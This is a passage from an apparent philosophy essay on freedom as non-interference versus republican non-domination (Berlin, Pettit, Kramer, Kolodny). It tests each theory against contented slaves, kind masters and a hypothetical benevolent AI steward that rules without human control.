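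Berlin has another objection to such a case, which concerns how the steward treats people. He draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that people create their own values. If that is true, a reformer who conditions people treats them as material to mould for his own purposes and degrades them, even if he does it for their benefit. Berlin directs this argument against the early utilitarians Helvétius and Bentham, who, as he describes them, were willing to use rewards and punishments to exploit people's slavery to their passions if it made the "slaves" happier. This is a serious objection, but it would apply even if people had lost no options.

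### People who understand why the door is shut

A defender of the steward might say that its people aren't conditioned, because they know which options it has closed, understand why, and agree with its reasons. Berlin discusses this kind of freedom in the fourth part of the essay, which covers philosophers who thought that reason sets people free. In their view, a schoolboy feels that his teacher is forcing a theorem on him until he understands the proof, and then he can't wish the theorem were false. A musician who has mastered a score doesn't feel bound by it. If a society's laws were as rational as mathematics, citizens who understood them would never want to break them, so the laws would never thwart them.

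Berlin concedes that this might follow if its assumptions were true, including that every political question has one correct answer, which any rational person could recognize. He doesn't believe that. He says at the start of the lecture that the remaining questions are technical, "capable of being settled by experts or machines", only where people already agree on their ends. People disagree about ends, so however good the steward was at finding means, some of its decisions would have to favour one person's ends over another's.

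The comparison with the musician also leaves out that he can depart from the score whenever he likes. The steward's people agree with its rules now, but the rules would still bind them if they changed their minds. Their agreement is worth more than the contentment of Berlin's conditioned subjects because they have thought about it, but by the open-doors standard, the options the steward has closed are still closed to them.

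### How much freedom is worth, and who controls the doors

Berlin's argument shows that the contented slave is unfree, but not that he would be better off free. Berlin accepts that freedom isn't everyone's most urgent need. He says that a destitute Egyptian peasant needs clothes or medicine before, and more than, personal liberty. He would himself give up some freedom to avoid widespread misery. But he insists that such a sacrifice, even when it is worthwhile, is a loss of freedom, because "liberty is liberty" and human happiness is something else. A welfarist can agree with all of this and still reply that the steward's people have made a good trade.

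Berlin does limit what somebody may do to people for their own good. Suppose the steward works out which career would suit each person best and closes off all the others, and everyone ends up in work they love. In his account of what Mill was defending, Berlin says that blocking every door but one in front of a man is "to sin against the truth that he is a man", with a life of his own to live. This holds however noble the prospect behind the remaining door is, and however benevolent the person who arranged it. The steward has therefore wronged these people even if each of them would have picked the same career anyway.

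Berlin's argument doesn't count against a ruler who leaves his subjects' options open, even if nobody chose him and nobody can remove him. Liberty in Berlin's sense is concerned with "the area of control, not with its source". He says a liberal-minded despot could conceivably allow his subjects a lot of personal freedom, and a democracy might allow its citizens less. The despot might be unjust and care little for order, virtue or knowledge, but in Berlin's view he meets Mill's standard as long as he doesn't curb his subjects' liberty, or curbs it less than many other governments would. Berlin accepts that self-government may on the whole protect people's liberties better, but he regards this as a fact about how governments tend to behave rather than part of what liberty is.

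By this standard an AI steward could leave people very free, and so could a master who really let his slave go wherever he liked. Berlin thought people's wish to govern themselves might be as deep as their wish to be left alone, and perhaps older, but that it was a wish for something different. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced on the Virtual Library's page, he warned that people who care only about who governs them may not mind how far their rulers pry into their lives, provided the rulers are sympathetic or understand their interests. He saw "no possibility of reconciliation" between the two ideas of freedom. Pettit thinks Berlin should have worried more about the despot, because a subject who can't gain an option by wanting less might still gain it by flattering the ruler who controls it.

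## Philip Pettit's argument that a kind master is still a master

Suppose the slave wants to visit the town, but his master has locked the gate to the road. The slave still wants to go, so he flatters his master by laughing at his jokes, admiring his horses and naming a son after him, until the master grows fond of him and unlocks the gate. The road and the chapel are now both open to the slave, so by Berlin's standard he is free to choose between them, though he gained this freedom through flattery.

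### Winning the master's favour

Pettit calls this "liberation by ingratiation", where ingratiation means keeping a powerful person well disposed so that he leaves you alone. In a 2011 article on Berlin, *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference*, Pettit used it to argue against freedom as non-interference, just as Berlin had used adaptation to argue against freedom as non-frustration. The argument has six steps, in which option A is taking the road and option B is going to chapel.

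1. Suppose that you are free in a choice between A and B as long as nobody interferes with either option.
2. If your master can close either option and is disposed to close A, you are unfree in this choice.
3. If he were well disposed towards you, he would leave both options open, and you would be free in it.
4. You may be able to make him well disposed by flattering him.
5. So you could make yourself free by ingratiation, while he kept all the power he had before.
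6. That is absurd, so the supposition in the first step is false.

Pettit's argument depends on the claim that you can't free yourself by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet", as the philosopher Thomas Simpson quotes him in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). I find this less obvious than the matching claim that you can't free yourself by adapting to your constraints. A prisoner who has learned to like his cell still can't leave it, but a courtier who charms a passport out of the king can go to France, and in ordinary English he is free to travel. Pettit must mean that the courtier can travel only as long as the king stays charmed.

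One of Pettit's illustrations is a horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose. The horse goes where it likes, but only while the rider is happy with the direction, because he is still holding the reins. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) calls this standby control. He suggests that Berlin might have come to accept his view, since Berlin once wrote that a free person needs room in which he is "legally accountable to no one for my movements". Someone who could block your movements is still someone to whom you are accountable, even if they never do so.

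Some defenders of freedom as non-interference think they can explain what is wrong with ingratiation without giving up their definition. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, borrows an example from Matthew Kramer in which Barry the bully won't let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest curries favour with him. According to Moen, Ernest gains no new freedom by grovelling, because he was always free to eat the apple after grovelling and never free to eat it otherwise. Barry has taken away the combination of eating the apple and keeping one's dignity, which is an ordinary loss of freedom through interference. Jonah Goldwater argues more generally that when republicans describe people as unfree although nobody interferes with them, somebody is in fact interfering.

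This explanation works for Barry because he demands something. The kind master in the stock case would leave his slave alone even if the slave were sullen and ungrateful, so he doesn't take away any combination of actions. The ingratiation argument applies to him only if we add that a slave who can't become free by earning his master's favour presumably can't become free by being given it unearned. That seems right to me, because a slave who inherits a kind master is luckier than one who had to flatter a harsh one, but both slaves depend on their master's favour.

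Ingratiation also reveals a problem with the other half of Goodin and Jackson's formula for expected interference. Training the slave lowered the chance that he would choose the road, whereas flattery lowers the chance that the master will interfere if he does. By this formula, a slave who flattered his master into leniency would be much freer, even though his legal position had not changed.

### The definition of domination

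In his colloquium paper *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) writes that one agent dominates another in a choice to the extent that the first has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. The agent may be a person or an organized body such as a company or a state. Pettit gives the example of an employer who can fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government, but lets her speak as she likes at election time. She has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks with the employer's permission.

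Republicans traditionally called this kind of power "arbitrary", and Pettit has changed his account of that word more than once. In *Republicanism* (1997), interference was arbitrary if nothing forced the person interfering to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judged those interests. In *The Determinacy of Republican Policy*, Pettit (2006) explains that the tracking must be forced because somebody might otherwise track people's interests only by good fortune. A kind master asks what his slave would like and does it, but only because he is kind. A ruler who serves what he thinks people's interests ought to be also fails the test, because the test uses their own judgement of their interests.

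This wording left a gap. A colonial governor might serve a king who will dismiss him unless he does what the colonists say is in their interests. The king's threat forces the governor to track those interests, but the colonists can do nothing if the king stops caring. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit instead referred to power that the people subject to it do not control. The change was smaller than it looks, since by 2006 he was already describing forced tracking as a form of control by the person subject to the power. But the new wording makes clear that even reliably good results are not enough.

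According to Moen, Pettit dropped the word "arbitrary" for two reasons. People often call an action arbitrary when it breaks established rules, but those rules may go against the interests of the people who live under them. The word also suggests moral wrongness, and Pettit wanted a test that people with different moral views could apply in the same way. Moen doubts that Pettit succeeded and thinks the new distinction still relies on moral judgements.

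Both reasons matter when the ruler is benevolent. Imagine an AI steward that publishes its rules, applies them with perfect consistency, and always reaches morally acceptable decisions. Its government isn't arbitrary in either everyday sense. But if its people can't change the rules or overturn a decision, they don't control the steward, and by the 2012 wording it dominates them.

In his 2026 paper, Pettit uses "arbitrary" again but says that it means something like "unchecked". He also distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference. The kind master never interferes capriciously or cruelly, but his power to interfere is still arbitrary in Pettit's sense because nothing would stop him if he changed his mind.

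Republicans disagree about who has to check power, as *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) acknowledges. Some think that the person at risk must exercise the control herself, at least indirectly, while others would accept control by allies or by well-designed laws. The master's power is unchecked on both views, since the slave has neither kind of protection. The disagreement would matter for the steward's people if a foreign government could switch the steward off. By the stricter standard, the steward would still have unchecked power over them, since they couldn't contest, limit or remove it themselves.

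### What limits a power and what does not

Very few people can interfere with others at no cost whatever, so Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree. How much one person dominates another depends on the difficulties and costs he would face if he tried to interfere. These can take several forms:

- Natural obstacles, such as a river that a master would have to cross to reach his slave.
- Protectors, such as police, courts or friends who would step in.
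- The victim's own ability to defend himself or retaliate.
- Penalties and other costs, including the contempt of the neighbours.

Pettit has reservations about retaliation. A society could reduce domination by arming everybody, but it might waste a lot of effort in an arms race. He thinks a state that protects people will usually reduce domination with less effort, as long as it doesn't dominate them itself. He also doesn't insist on legal penalties for everything, because the prospect of being slighted or ostracized is sometimes enough to restrain the powerful.

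In his *Narrative*, Douglass describes how he limited a white man's power over him while he was a slave. At sixteen he was hired out to Edward Covey, a farmer known for breaking difficult slaves, who whipped him regularly for six months. One morning Douglass fought back, and they struggled for nearly two hours. Covey never whipped him again. Douglass wondered why Covey hadn't sent him to the public whipping post. His best guess was that Covey would have ruined his reputation by admitting that a boy had beaten him, though this explanation didn't entirely satisfy him. Covey had not become any kinder, but by Pettit's standard the fight did reduce his power, though only very partially, because it gave him something to lose.

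Pettit does not count kindness, a distaste for violence, the habit of leaving people alone, or even moral conviction as checks on a master's power. Simpson quotes a passage from *On the People's Terms* in which Pettit says that a man who believes it is wrong to interfere may still interfere out of weakness or malice, so only external checks can contain his domination.

A small calculation shows why Pettit treats kindness differently from the items on the list. We can split the chance that somebody will interfere into two parts:

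chance of interference = chance that he wants to × chance that he would succeed if he wanted to

Kindness lowers the first number, and checks lower the second. The figures below are invented to bring out the difference.

| Person with power | Chance that he wants to interfere | Chance that he would succeed | Chance of interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind master, no checks | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Hostile neighbour, restrained by the courts | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
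| Master who is certain to stay kind, no checks | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The kind master's slave and the hostile man's neighbour face the same risk of interference, but only the slave lives at someone else's discretion. Lovett and Pettit deny that republicans ignore probability. They say republicans want people's protection to work as reliably as possible whenever a powerful person turns hostile, however unlikely that is. In the table, this means lowering the figures in the third column, not just those in the fourth.

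In his 2024 chapter, Pettit says that the degree of domination can vary with how "psychologically congenial" the powerful person finds intrusion. A squeamish master would then dominate his slave less than a sadist would, and it's hard to see how this fits with ignoring the master's tastes. Simpson's footnotes point to a possible compromise that Pettit proposed in 2008. On this view, a check inside the powerful person's own mind counts only if it disables him, as a phobia does. Fainting at the sight of blood would count because it prevents a master from whipping anyone, however much he wants to, but he could overcome a mere dislike of whipping.

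The neighbours' contempt counts as a check on the master's power but his own guilt does not, even though years of guilt can be a worse punishment than a small fine. If he stopped caring about his slave, his neighbours would still despise him for whipping the man, but his guilt would probably disappear along with the kindness that had restrained him.

### A master whose goodwill is certain

Even slaves with kind masters had reason to worry. Their masters died, went bankrupt, or left the plantation to a nephew, and slaves who had lived together for decades could be sold to pay the debts. Philosophers can remove these worries by stipulating a master who will live as long as his slave does, will never need money, and is certain never to interfere. His slave has no use for flattery, because there is no risk for it to reduce, and it is no longer clear what he has to complain about.

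Pettit replies that we can't see someone as a responsible agent and also as certain to act one way. If we regard the master as responsible, we have to think that it is up to him whether he is kind or unkind. If we were as sure of his kindness as we are that a dropped stone will fall, we would be treating him as a mechanism. On this view, the imagined case requires us to think of the master in two incompatible ways.

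I don't think this reply works as it stands. A woman who leaves her baby with her mother is certain that the grandmother won't sell it. Yet she doesn't regard her mother as a mechanism, and she would praise her as trustworthy. Her certainty comes from knowing her mother's character, and character is a large part of what we hold people responsible for. To think that an action is up to someone, we must believe that she *could* do otherwise, but not that there is any chance she *will*.

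The same distinction gives Pettit a better answer, which he develops in the 2026 paper. He separates two reasons for concern about a powerful person. The first is that the person may interfere with you, and this reason weakens as interference becomes less probable. The second is that you are under the person's power, and this reason applies however improbable interference is. Certainty about the master's goodwill removes the first reason completely but leaves the second. Someone who cares only about what will happen to the slave won't be persuaded, but they then disagree with Pettit about what freedom is for. Pettit no longer has to deny that a good man's conduct can be certain.

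To prevent a misunderstanding of this answer, Pettit distinguishes what is possible *for* an agent from the bare possibility *that* something will happen. In Douglass's Maryland, a free black man might be kidnapped and sold into slavery. Somebody might one day have a master's power over him, and he had reason to fear this to the extent that it was likely, but nobody had that power yet. A slave was already under a master's power, because it was possible for a particular man to sell him that afternoon.

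Simpson gives an example in which disregarding sincere conviction looks wrong. In living memory, villagers in parts of India lynched Dalits, people at the bottom of the caste system, for drawing water from wells that the upper castes used. Simpson imagines a young Dalit with a knife who is strong enough to fight off any single attacker, so his safety depends on whether bystanders would join an angry Brahmin in attacking him. Now suppose that all the villagers have sincerely come to reject caste, and the young man pumps water without giving it a thought. Simpson argues that by Pettit's rule he is no freer than before, because nothing external restrains the villagers, who could abandon their convictions as easily as the kind master could abandon his benevolence.

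Pettit can avoid this result. In the 2026 paper he says that the hostile customers of a café dominate someone who walks in if each of them knows that the others would back him up in taunting the newcomer. The reformed villagers know that they would get no such support from one another, so if one of them went back to his old opinions, the young man could defend himself. The villagers' change of heart therefore does matter, because each of them now stands in the way of any other who might turn violent. The kind master's goodwill can't protect his slave in this way, because the slave needs protection from the master himself. An AI steward that nobody else can restrain is in the same position as the master.

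### Domination without knowing or minding

By Pettit's standard, a person can also be dominated without knowing or resenting it, so the contented slave is still dominated. His 2026 paper describes someone who finds out only afterwards that another person had power over her basic liberties, meaning choices such as where to live, what to say and whom to associate with. He says she will recognize that she was badly placed even before she found out.

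Suppose a planter brings up a slave's daughter with his own children and never tells her that he owns her. She is happy and assumes she is as free as they are. At twenty she finds the ownership papers in his desk. She would naturally say that she had been in his power since she was born, and that all her happy years had depended on his not using it. It would be odd for her to say that she lost her freedom when she found the papers.

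Pettit thinks, however, that the planter dominates the girl only if he knows about his power, because an agent who doesn't realize he could interfere isn't in a position to do so. If the planter had forgotten that he owned her, he wouldn't dominate her until he remembered, though she would be in danger of domination.

Protection doesn't depend on the protected person knowing about it either. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies in the blood, which make a person immune to a disease just by being there. She is immune even if she has never heard of antibodies, and a hypochondriac who has them is as immune as anyone else. In the same way, people can have secure rights and still feel oppressed.

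The contented slave, unlike the planter's ward, usually knows exactly what his master could do to him but doesn't mind. Pettit argues that he is still dominated, because domination depends on what the master is able to do, not on how the slave feels about it. Domination therefore differs from what the philosopher Niko Kolodny calls subordination, which requires the people involved to recognize their difference in power.

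Pettit uses the marriage in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* to show that the powerful person's feelings do little to change the relationship. Even if Torvald wished his wife Nora only good, and regretted the power that the law gave him over her, he would go on dominating her until the law or the culture changed. He would not necessarily be to blame for dominating her. Lovett and Pettit spread the responsibility widely, to include northerners who helped to keep slavery going by enforcing the Fugitive Slave Act and employers who made wives more dependent on their husbands by refusing to hire women.

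### The eyeball test

Complete protection against other people is impossible, so Pettit needs to say how much is enough. Under his "eyeball test," people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from the other's power to interfere. Lovett and Pettit describe the test as rough and ready. It allows that some people may be able to inflict trivial penalties on others, and it applies to a person's basic liberties rather than to every choice she makes.

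The words "good reason" are essential. If Pettit asked only whether people feel fear, a contented slave who was fond of his master would pass the test, as would a slave too brave or too angry to be afraid, and a shy woman with excellent legal protection might fail. Anyone could then become free by changing his feelings, and Pettit would have repeated the mistake that Berlin found in freedom as non-frustration. Pettit says explicitly that someone too timid to enjoy her free status still has it, and that someone too defiant to accept his lack of it is still dominated. He also excludes deference that has another source, such as the wish to win someone's affection.

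The slave who complained about Colonel Lloyd to his face, without recognizing him, shows that a person can feel no fear despite having every reason to be afraid.

Pettit says that local standards determine what counts as a good reason, which could cause trouble in a society that has long lived with unchecked power. If everybody has grown up under the steward, even the boldest may think that only a neurotic would worry about the steward's power. Pettit's 2012 version of the test, which Moen quotes, uses the society's most demanding standards to decide what is mere timidity, but if the whole society had adapted, those standards might have adapted too. Pettit would do better to let local standards settle how much courage we can expect of people, and to treat what the steward is able to do to them as a matter of fact.

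The test is also awkward to apply to a master whose goodwill is certain. By Pettit's definition he dominates his slave, but the slave doesn't seem to have good reason to fear him. Pettit could say that the slave still has reason for deference, because he needs his master's permission to go to town. But if that permission is certain and the slave never has to ask for it, it is hard to say how he would defer to his master.

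## Objections to Pettit: harmless power and social rank

A slave may not seem to lose anything by having a master he never has to fear or defer to, and the political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer would agree. They defend freedom as non-interference and think a careful version of this view can explain, without the idea of domination, what is wrong in nearly every case Pettit describes.

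### Counting combinations

Berlin's image treats options as separate doors, but people usually want to do several things together. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, uses the highwayman's threat "your money or your life" to show why Carter and Kramer count combinations of actions rather than single actions. The highwayman leaves you free to keep your money or your life, but not both.

On their view, a person's overall freedom depends on how many combinations of actions are open to her, either at once or one after another. Nobody can be sure which combinations other people will block in the future, so future ones count in proportion to the probability that she could carry them out. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, describes overall freedom as a fraction that takes in both what a person is free to do and what other people prevent her from doing, but not what nature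 prevents. He can't run a mile in under three minutes, but nobody is stopping him, so he calls this a mere inability. There are infinitely many such inabilities, and including them would make the fraction meaningless.

Suppose a slave at his master's table may speak his mind or keep quiet, and may bow or stand upright. But if he starts to speak without bowing, the overseer drags him out.

- Speaking freely while bowing is open.
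- Speaking freely without bowing is closed.
- Keeping quiet while bowing is open.
- Keeping quiet without bowing is open.

A list of single actions would show no loss, because the slave can speak and he can stand upright. A list of combinations shows that he has only three of the four, because he can't speak while standing upright. Flattery doesn't give him that fourth combination, just as grovelling gained Ernest no new freedom from Barry the bully.

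Contentment doesn't improve the slave's score either. Unlike Goodin and Jackson's formula, Carter and Kramer's measure doesn't depend on how likely he is to choose each option. He has three combinations out of four whether he enjoys bowing or hates it.

A small restriction becomes a large one over time, because it limits the combinations of actions available across many days. Over two days the slave could act in sixteen ways (four times four), but only nine are open (three times three). The table extends this to ten days and adds masters who enforce the rule only sometimes. The probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that each master decides afresh every day whether to enforce the rule.

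| Master | Chance that he stops a slave who speaks without bowing | Expected share of combinations open on one day | Expected share open over ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Moody | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.26 |
| Kind | 0.01 | 0.9975 | 0.98 |
| Certain never to interfere | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The strict master takes away most of his slave's freedom with a single rule about bowing. The kind master takes away very little, and the master whose goodwill is certain takes away nothing. Carter would reply that hardly any master's goodwill is certain, and that a real master almost always makes future interference with his slave more likely and so reduces the slave's overall freedom.

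That claim describes how masters usually behave, and it has exceptions. Boccacci borrows one from the philosopher Harbour. A slave has a kind master who rarely asks her to work and lets her use his ample resources as she likes. She has no skills, and if he freed her she would be destitute, and other people would constantly get in her way. She probably has more combinations open to her as a slave than she would if free. Fitzhugh said that slaves were in some sense the freest people in the world, and by this measure he could have been right about her.

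In ordinary politics the two theories may not differ much. Moen argues that the best way to increase people's overall freedom is to give them rights that the law reliably enforces, and that people with such rights can also pass Pettit's eyeball test. The theories give different answers when someone has great power but is very unlikely to use it.

### The gentle giant

Kramer's best-known example of harmless power is a giant who grows up in a village. She is so much stronger and cleverer than everyone else that she could make them all do as she liked. But she loathes the thought of interfering with them, and she moves to distant hills to avoid even meeting them. The chance that she will ever restrict anybody's choices is effectively zero. Kramer finds it very hard to believe that she makes the villagers unfree.

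The two sides disagree about the case because they define freedom differently. For Kramer, you are unfree to do something if other people's actions, or their *dispositions* to act, would prevent you from doing it. A master who is disposed to stop his slave at the gate therefore makes him unfree to leave, even if the slave never tries. The giant has no such disposition. Pettit, however, asks what she could do if her wishes changed, and she could do anything.

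In a second example, without the distant hills, Sue can reach her flat only by lift, and a woman called Tania stands in front of the button. Tania is strong enough to keep Sue out, and no law restrains her, but she steps aside whenever Sue approaches. If Tania were not there, Sue would press the same button at the same times and get home just as easily. By Kramer's measure, Sue is equally free with or without Tania there, whereas Pettit would say that she is freer without her.

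Most people will probably find Tania harder to dismiss than the giant. But this may be because we don't quite believe the description of her. Someone who stands in front of a lift all day seems to have some interest in stopping people, so we may be reacting to a risk that we are meant to ignore.

Pettit can answer with his distinction between a phobia and a mere dislike. The giant dominates the villagers if she merely hates the idea of laying hands on them, but not if a phobia makes her unable to do it. This isn't unfair to her, though it sounds so, because Pettit isn't accusing her of anything, just as he wasn't accusing Torvald. He has to say only that the villagers are in her power, not that they should worry.

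Critics reply that if power is enough for domination, domination is everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions muscular people who could overpower their neighbours, persuasive people who could talk the gullible out of their savings, and carers who could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. Pettit can answer most of these cases by pointing to the police. A strong man who attacked his neighbour would probably go to prison, so his power is not unchecked. The giant is different only because nobody could arrest her. Pettit does accept the uncomfortable result that where there is no law, loving parents dominate their children as much as unloving ones do.

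Some critics would rather count only actual or attempted interference as domination. By this definition, the giant and the carers don't dominate anyone. But a violent husband wouldn't dominate his wife either, as long as she managed to avoid his blows by flattering him or staying out of his way.

The giant may also seem innocent for a reason unrelated to the villagers' freedom. She can't get rid of her strength, and she has done the next best thing by moving away. A slaveholder who is certain never to use his power could sign it away at any time, and we wonder why he doesn't. So the example may show that the giant has done nothing wrong without showing that the villagers are as free as they would be if she didn't exist.

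An AI steward differs from a gentle giant because it governs. Every day it sets taxes, decides lawsuits and rules out some combinations of actions, and Carter and Kramer would count all of those combinations. They would then have to compare the total with what people could do under some other government, and people might be able to do more under the steward. Boccacci mentions the old claim that Mussolini made the trains run on time. If he did, some Italians may have had more combinations of journeys open to them under his rule than after it.

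Boccacci proposes that a master who never interferes leaves the quantity of his slave's freedom unchanged but lowers its value, so he thinks a theory that considers only quantity misses something. On his account, freedom can be valuable in several ways, including as an end in itself. Following Carter, he also thinks that even options we don't want have value, because we can't predict what we will want later. For example, a woman who dislikes smoking may still be glad that the choice is hers, and she may take it up later.

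The contented slave is a problem for this attractive compromise. If the value of freedom depends on how much a person values it, then a slave who doesn't mind having a master has lost little or nothing. Boccacci's argument works for such a slave only if freedom has value regardless of the slave's opinion of it, which a welfarist who counts only contentment will deny.

### Could everyone gang up on you?

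Simpson argues that if Pettit were right about unchecked power, nobody could ever be free.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could control him together, though none could alone. All three are benevolent and have no plans to combine. Simpson thinks the slave is still unfree, because he does what he wants only with their joint permission, and it would still make sense for him to flatter them. But everybody is in a similar position, because enough of your neighbours could overpower you if they acted together, however strong you are. Simpson quotes Hobbes's remark that the weakest man can kill the strongest "by confederacy with others", and adds that this includes kings, presidents and generals.

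Simpson argues, roughly, that Pettit can't simply say a crowd has no power until it organizes itself, because Pettit's own theory relies on what a crowd could do.

1. A state that is strong enough to protect you from other people is strong enough to dominate you.
2. Only the people, acting together, can keep such a state in check.
3. The people are not a single organized agent, as a company is. They must have this power because they *could* combine, even when they haven't done so.
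4. If the mere possibility of combining gives people a power, then your fellow citizens also have the power to combine against you.
5. Nobody else is in a position to check that power.
6. So either the state dominates you, or your fellow citizens do.

Simpson supports the third step with the example of holidaymakers who see a swimmer in difficulty. None of them can reach him alone, but they could form a chain by linking arms. If someone shouts "Can we save him?", the right answer is yes, even though nobody has linked arms yet.

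Lovett and Pettit reject the fourth step. They describe a woman who jogs through the same park every evening. Any two people living nearby could overpower her, though none of them could do it alone. Suppose that two of them would each like to attack her and would be willing to do it together. Lovett and Pettit say that this pair still can't attack her as a team unless three conditions hold:

- Each of them wants the two of them to do it.
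- Each knows that the other wants it, and knows that the other knows.
- Both know of a way to do it, such as a place and time to meet.

The second and third conditions normally fail. Neither of the two knows about the other, and in a reasonably healthy society it is dangerous to ask people to help attack a jogger. The two are not yet a team that dominates her, though they might one day become one.

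The holidaymakers on the beach meet all three conditions almost at once, since each can assume that the others want to save the swimmer and everyone can see how to do it. Lovett and Pettit think that citizens of a healthy democracy are in a similar position towards their government. Anyone who protested against an abuse of power could expect support, while someone who proposed persecuting a randomly chosen neighbour could not. Lovett and Pettit admit that citizens may be unable to act together in this way where the government intimidates them or where they are too apathetic.

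In his 2026 paper, Pettit explains the difference in terms of plans. Some groups, such as a local council, can work out a new plan for almost any situation. Others can only carry out plans they already have, like lifeguards who know what to do about a cramp or a rip current. He thinks the people of a democracy are like the lifeguards. They have established ways of voting, suing and protesting, but no established way of ganging up on one citizen. Similarly, drivers can avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but those rules give them no way to join forces against cyclists.

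Kolodny objects that the people wouldn't have to attack anyone themselves, because they could stop restraining the state and let it do the persecuting. Pettit answers that having a plan for restraining the state doesn't mean having a plan for ceasing to restrain it. He compares Kolodny's mistake to one made by the sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie, who argued that since subjects keep a despot in power by obeying him and paying his taxes, they must be able to bring him down by stopping. But if no subject has reason to expect the others to stop, they may have no way of doing it together. Similarly, an AI steward's rule might well collapse if everyone refused to cooperate, but it wouldn't follow that its people were able to end it.

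The reply shows that republican freedom is possible, but the jogger is free only because the two men who would like to attack her have never discussed it. Kolodny says that this sort of ignorance is hardly an external constraint, and that it may not last. Pettit grants that the men may find out about each other, but says this would make her domination likely, not actual. Her protection against future gangs is then a matter of probability, which is what Carter and Kramer said about protection against a master.

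Lovett and Pettit also concede that Simpson's slave may have good reason to fear his three masters, and to defer to them, before the masters can act as a team. They attribute his fear to the chance that the masters will acquire that ability, and say that he is not dominated until they do. This is hard to reconcile with Pettit's argument from ingratiation, because the slave has good reason to ingratiate himself with his masters even though, by Pettit's definition, they may not dominate him.

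All of this concerns groups, but a kind master can whip his slave, and the steward can overrule someone, without anyone's help.

### Rank instead of power

Kolodny also thinks Pettit has misidentified what is wrong with having a master. According to a 2024 review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Kolodny's book *The Pecking Order* (2023) argues that people have claims against inferiority, that is, against being subordinate to others in a hierarchy of unequal power, authority or regard.

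Kolodny explains why we need such claims in *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, where he considers a boss who has good business reasons to fire an employee and equally good reasons to keep him. The boss would do nothing wrong by firing him. Instead he says, "Unless you wash my car, you're fired." The employee is now better off than if he had been fired, since he can keep his job by washing the car. Yet the boss has wronged him. Kolodny concludes that the employee can't be complaining that he is worse off than he should be. Nor has anyone touched his body or his property. Kolodny suggests that the boss has treated the employee as an inferior.

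Not all inferiority depends on one person's power over another. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) imagines a law that sets harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaulting white people than for assaulting black people, although both punishments deter attackers equally well. Black people are as safe as white people, and nobody has gained any power over them, but the law still ranks them lower. It is hard to see how Pettit could object to this law by appealing to domination alone.

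Kolodny still uses the language of freedom, describing one kind as having no master, which even a solitary hermit enjoys. But he thinks having a master is objectionable because another person stands above you, whereas Pettit thinks the problem is that the master could interfere with you. Slavery can't show which of them is right, since a slave has both complaints. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined".

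The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases that separate the complaint about unchecked power from the complaint about inferior rank. In one, two equally skilled gunslingers face each other in a place without law. Neither ranks above the other, but each could kill the other. Andreas Schmidt, who devised the example, says that they dominate each other. Callum Zavos MacRae disagrees, because he thinks that domination was always a complaint about unequal status. The case supports Pettit, because the gunslingers' equality doesn't protect either of them from the other. In the second case, a man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slaveholder. He has the slaveholder at his mercy for the moment, but it would be strange to call him the slaveholder's superior. This gives Kolodny some support, because it shows that power over someone doesn't amount to rank.

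### Whether both parties have to notice

Pettit's 2026 paper compares subordination with domination point by point. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks that a difference in power subordinates someone only if the people involved register it. Suppose Hyman has power over Loman. This can turn into subordination in three ways:

- Hyman uses his power.
- Hyman endorses his power, for example by welcoming it or accepting gifts meant to placate him.
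- Loman submits to it, for example by feeling afraid of what Hyman might do, or grateful for what he hasn't done.

By this account, a slave who is grateful that his master doesn't whip him is subordinated *because* he is grateful. Dew took slaves' devotion to good masters as a point in favour of slavery. On this view, though, a slave's contentment could count in his master's favour only if he were as indifferent to his master as Diogenes was to the man who bought him.

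Pettit infers that either party could undo the subordination alone, the master by refusing to use or endorse his power, or the slave by refusing to submit. If that were right, Torvald's goodwill towards Nora in *A Doll's House* would solve her problem without any change in the law, provided he took no pleasure in the power the law gave him. Pettit adds that weaker people would have a moral duty to be indifferent or defiant, and could blame themselves for their subordination if they were not. It would be terrible to tell this to the slaves Douglass describes, who said they were contented for fear that a spy was listening.

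But the inference seems too quick. If any one of the three conditions is enough for subordination, then when one person gives up his part in it, the other's part remains. Torvald may regret his power while Nora still feels grateful to him for not using it. A slave may despise his master while the master still enjoys his mastery. Ending the subordination would normally require both people to change their attitudes, and changing the law would be much more reliable than waiting for that. Pettit's position is easier to defend if he says only that subordination *could* end without any change in the law, whereas the master's domination could not.

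It is also unclear how strictly Kolodny requires people to notice their rank. In the workplace paper, he says that inferiority can consist in one person having more power over another than the other has in return, without adding that anyone must be aware of it. Citing Kolodny's book, Valliere argues in *Hierarchy and Anarchy* that people who discovered an unrecognized hierarchy would complain about the inferiority they had suffered before the discovery. If Pettit has read Kolodny correctly, the slave's daughter who finds her ownership papers at twenty wasn't subordinate while she knew nothing of them and nobody acted on them. If unrecognized power is enough, she was subordinate from birth, and Kolodny's verdict on her is much closer to Pettit's.

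### A ruler who is nobody's superior

Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can stand above or below one another. He says it would be a category mistake to ask whether you are the equal of Indonesia, the Roman Catholic Church or Procter & Gamble. But the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", and those people may be your superiors. Kolodny thinks officials can avoid being superiors if, among other things, they use their power only for impersonal reasons, answer to the citizens and live under the same laws.

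If an AI steward can't rank above anyone and no human controls it, the people under it have no superior. Epictetus told a senator that having the same master as everyone else was no consolation. On Kolodny's view, it might be a very good consolation when the master is a machine, because people who are all equally subject to it can still be one another's equals.

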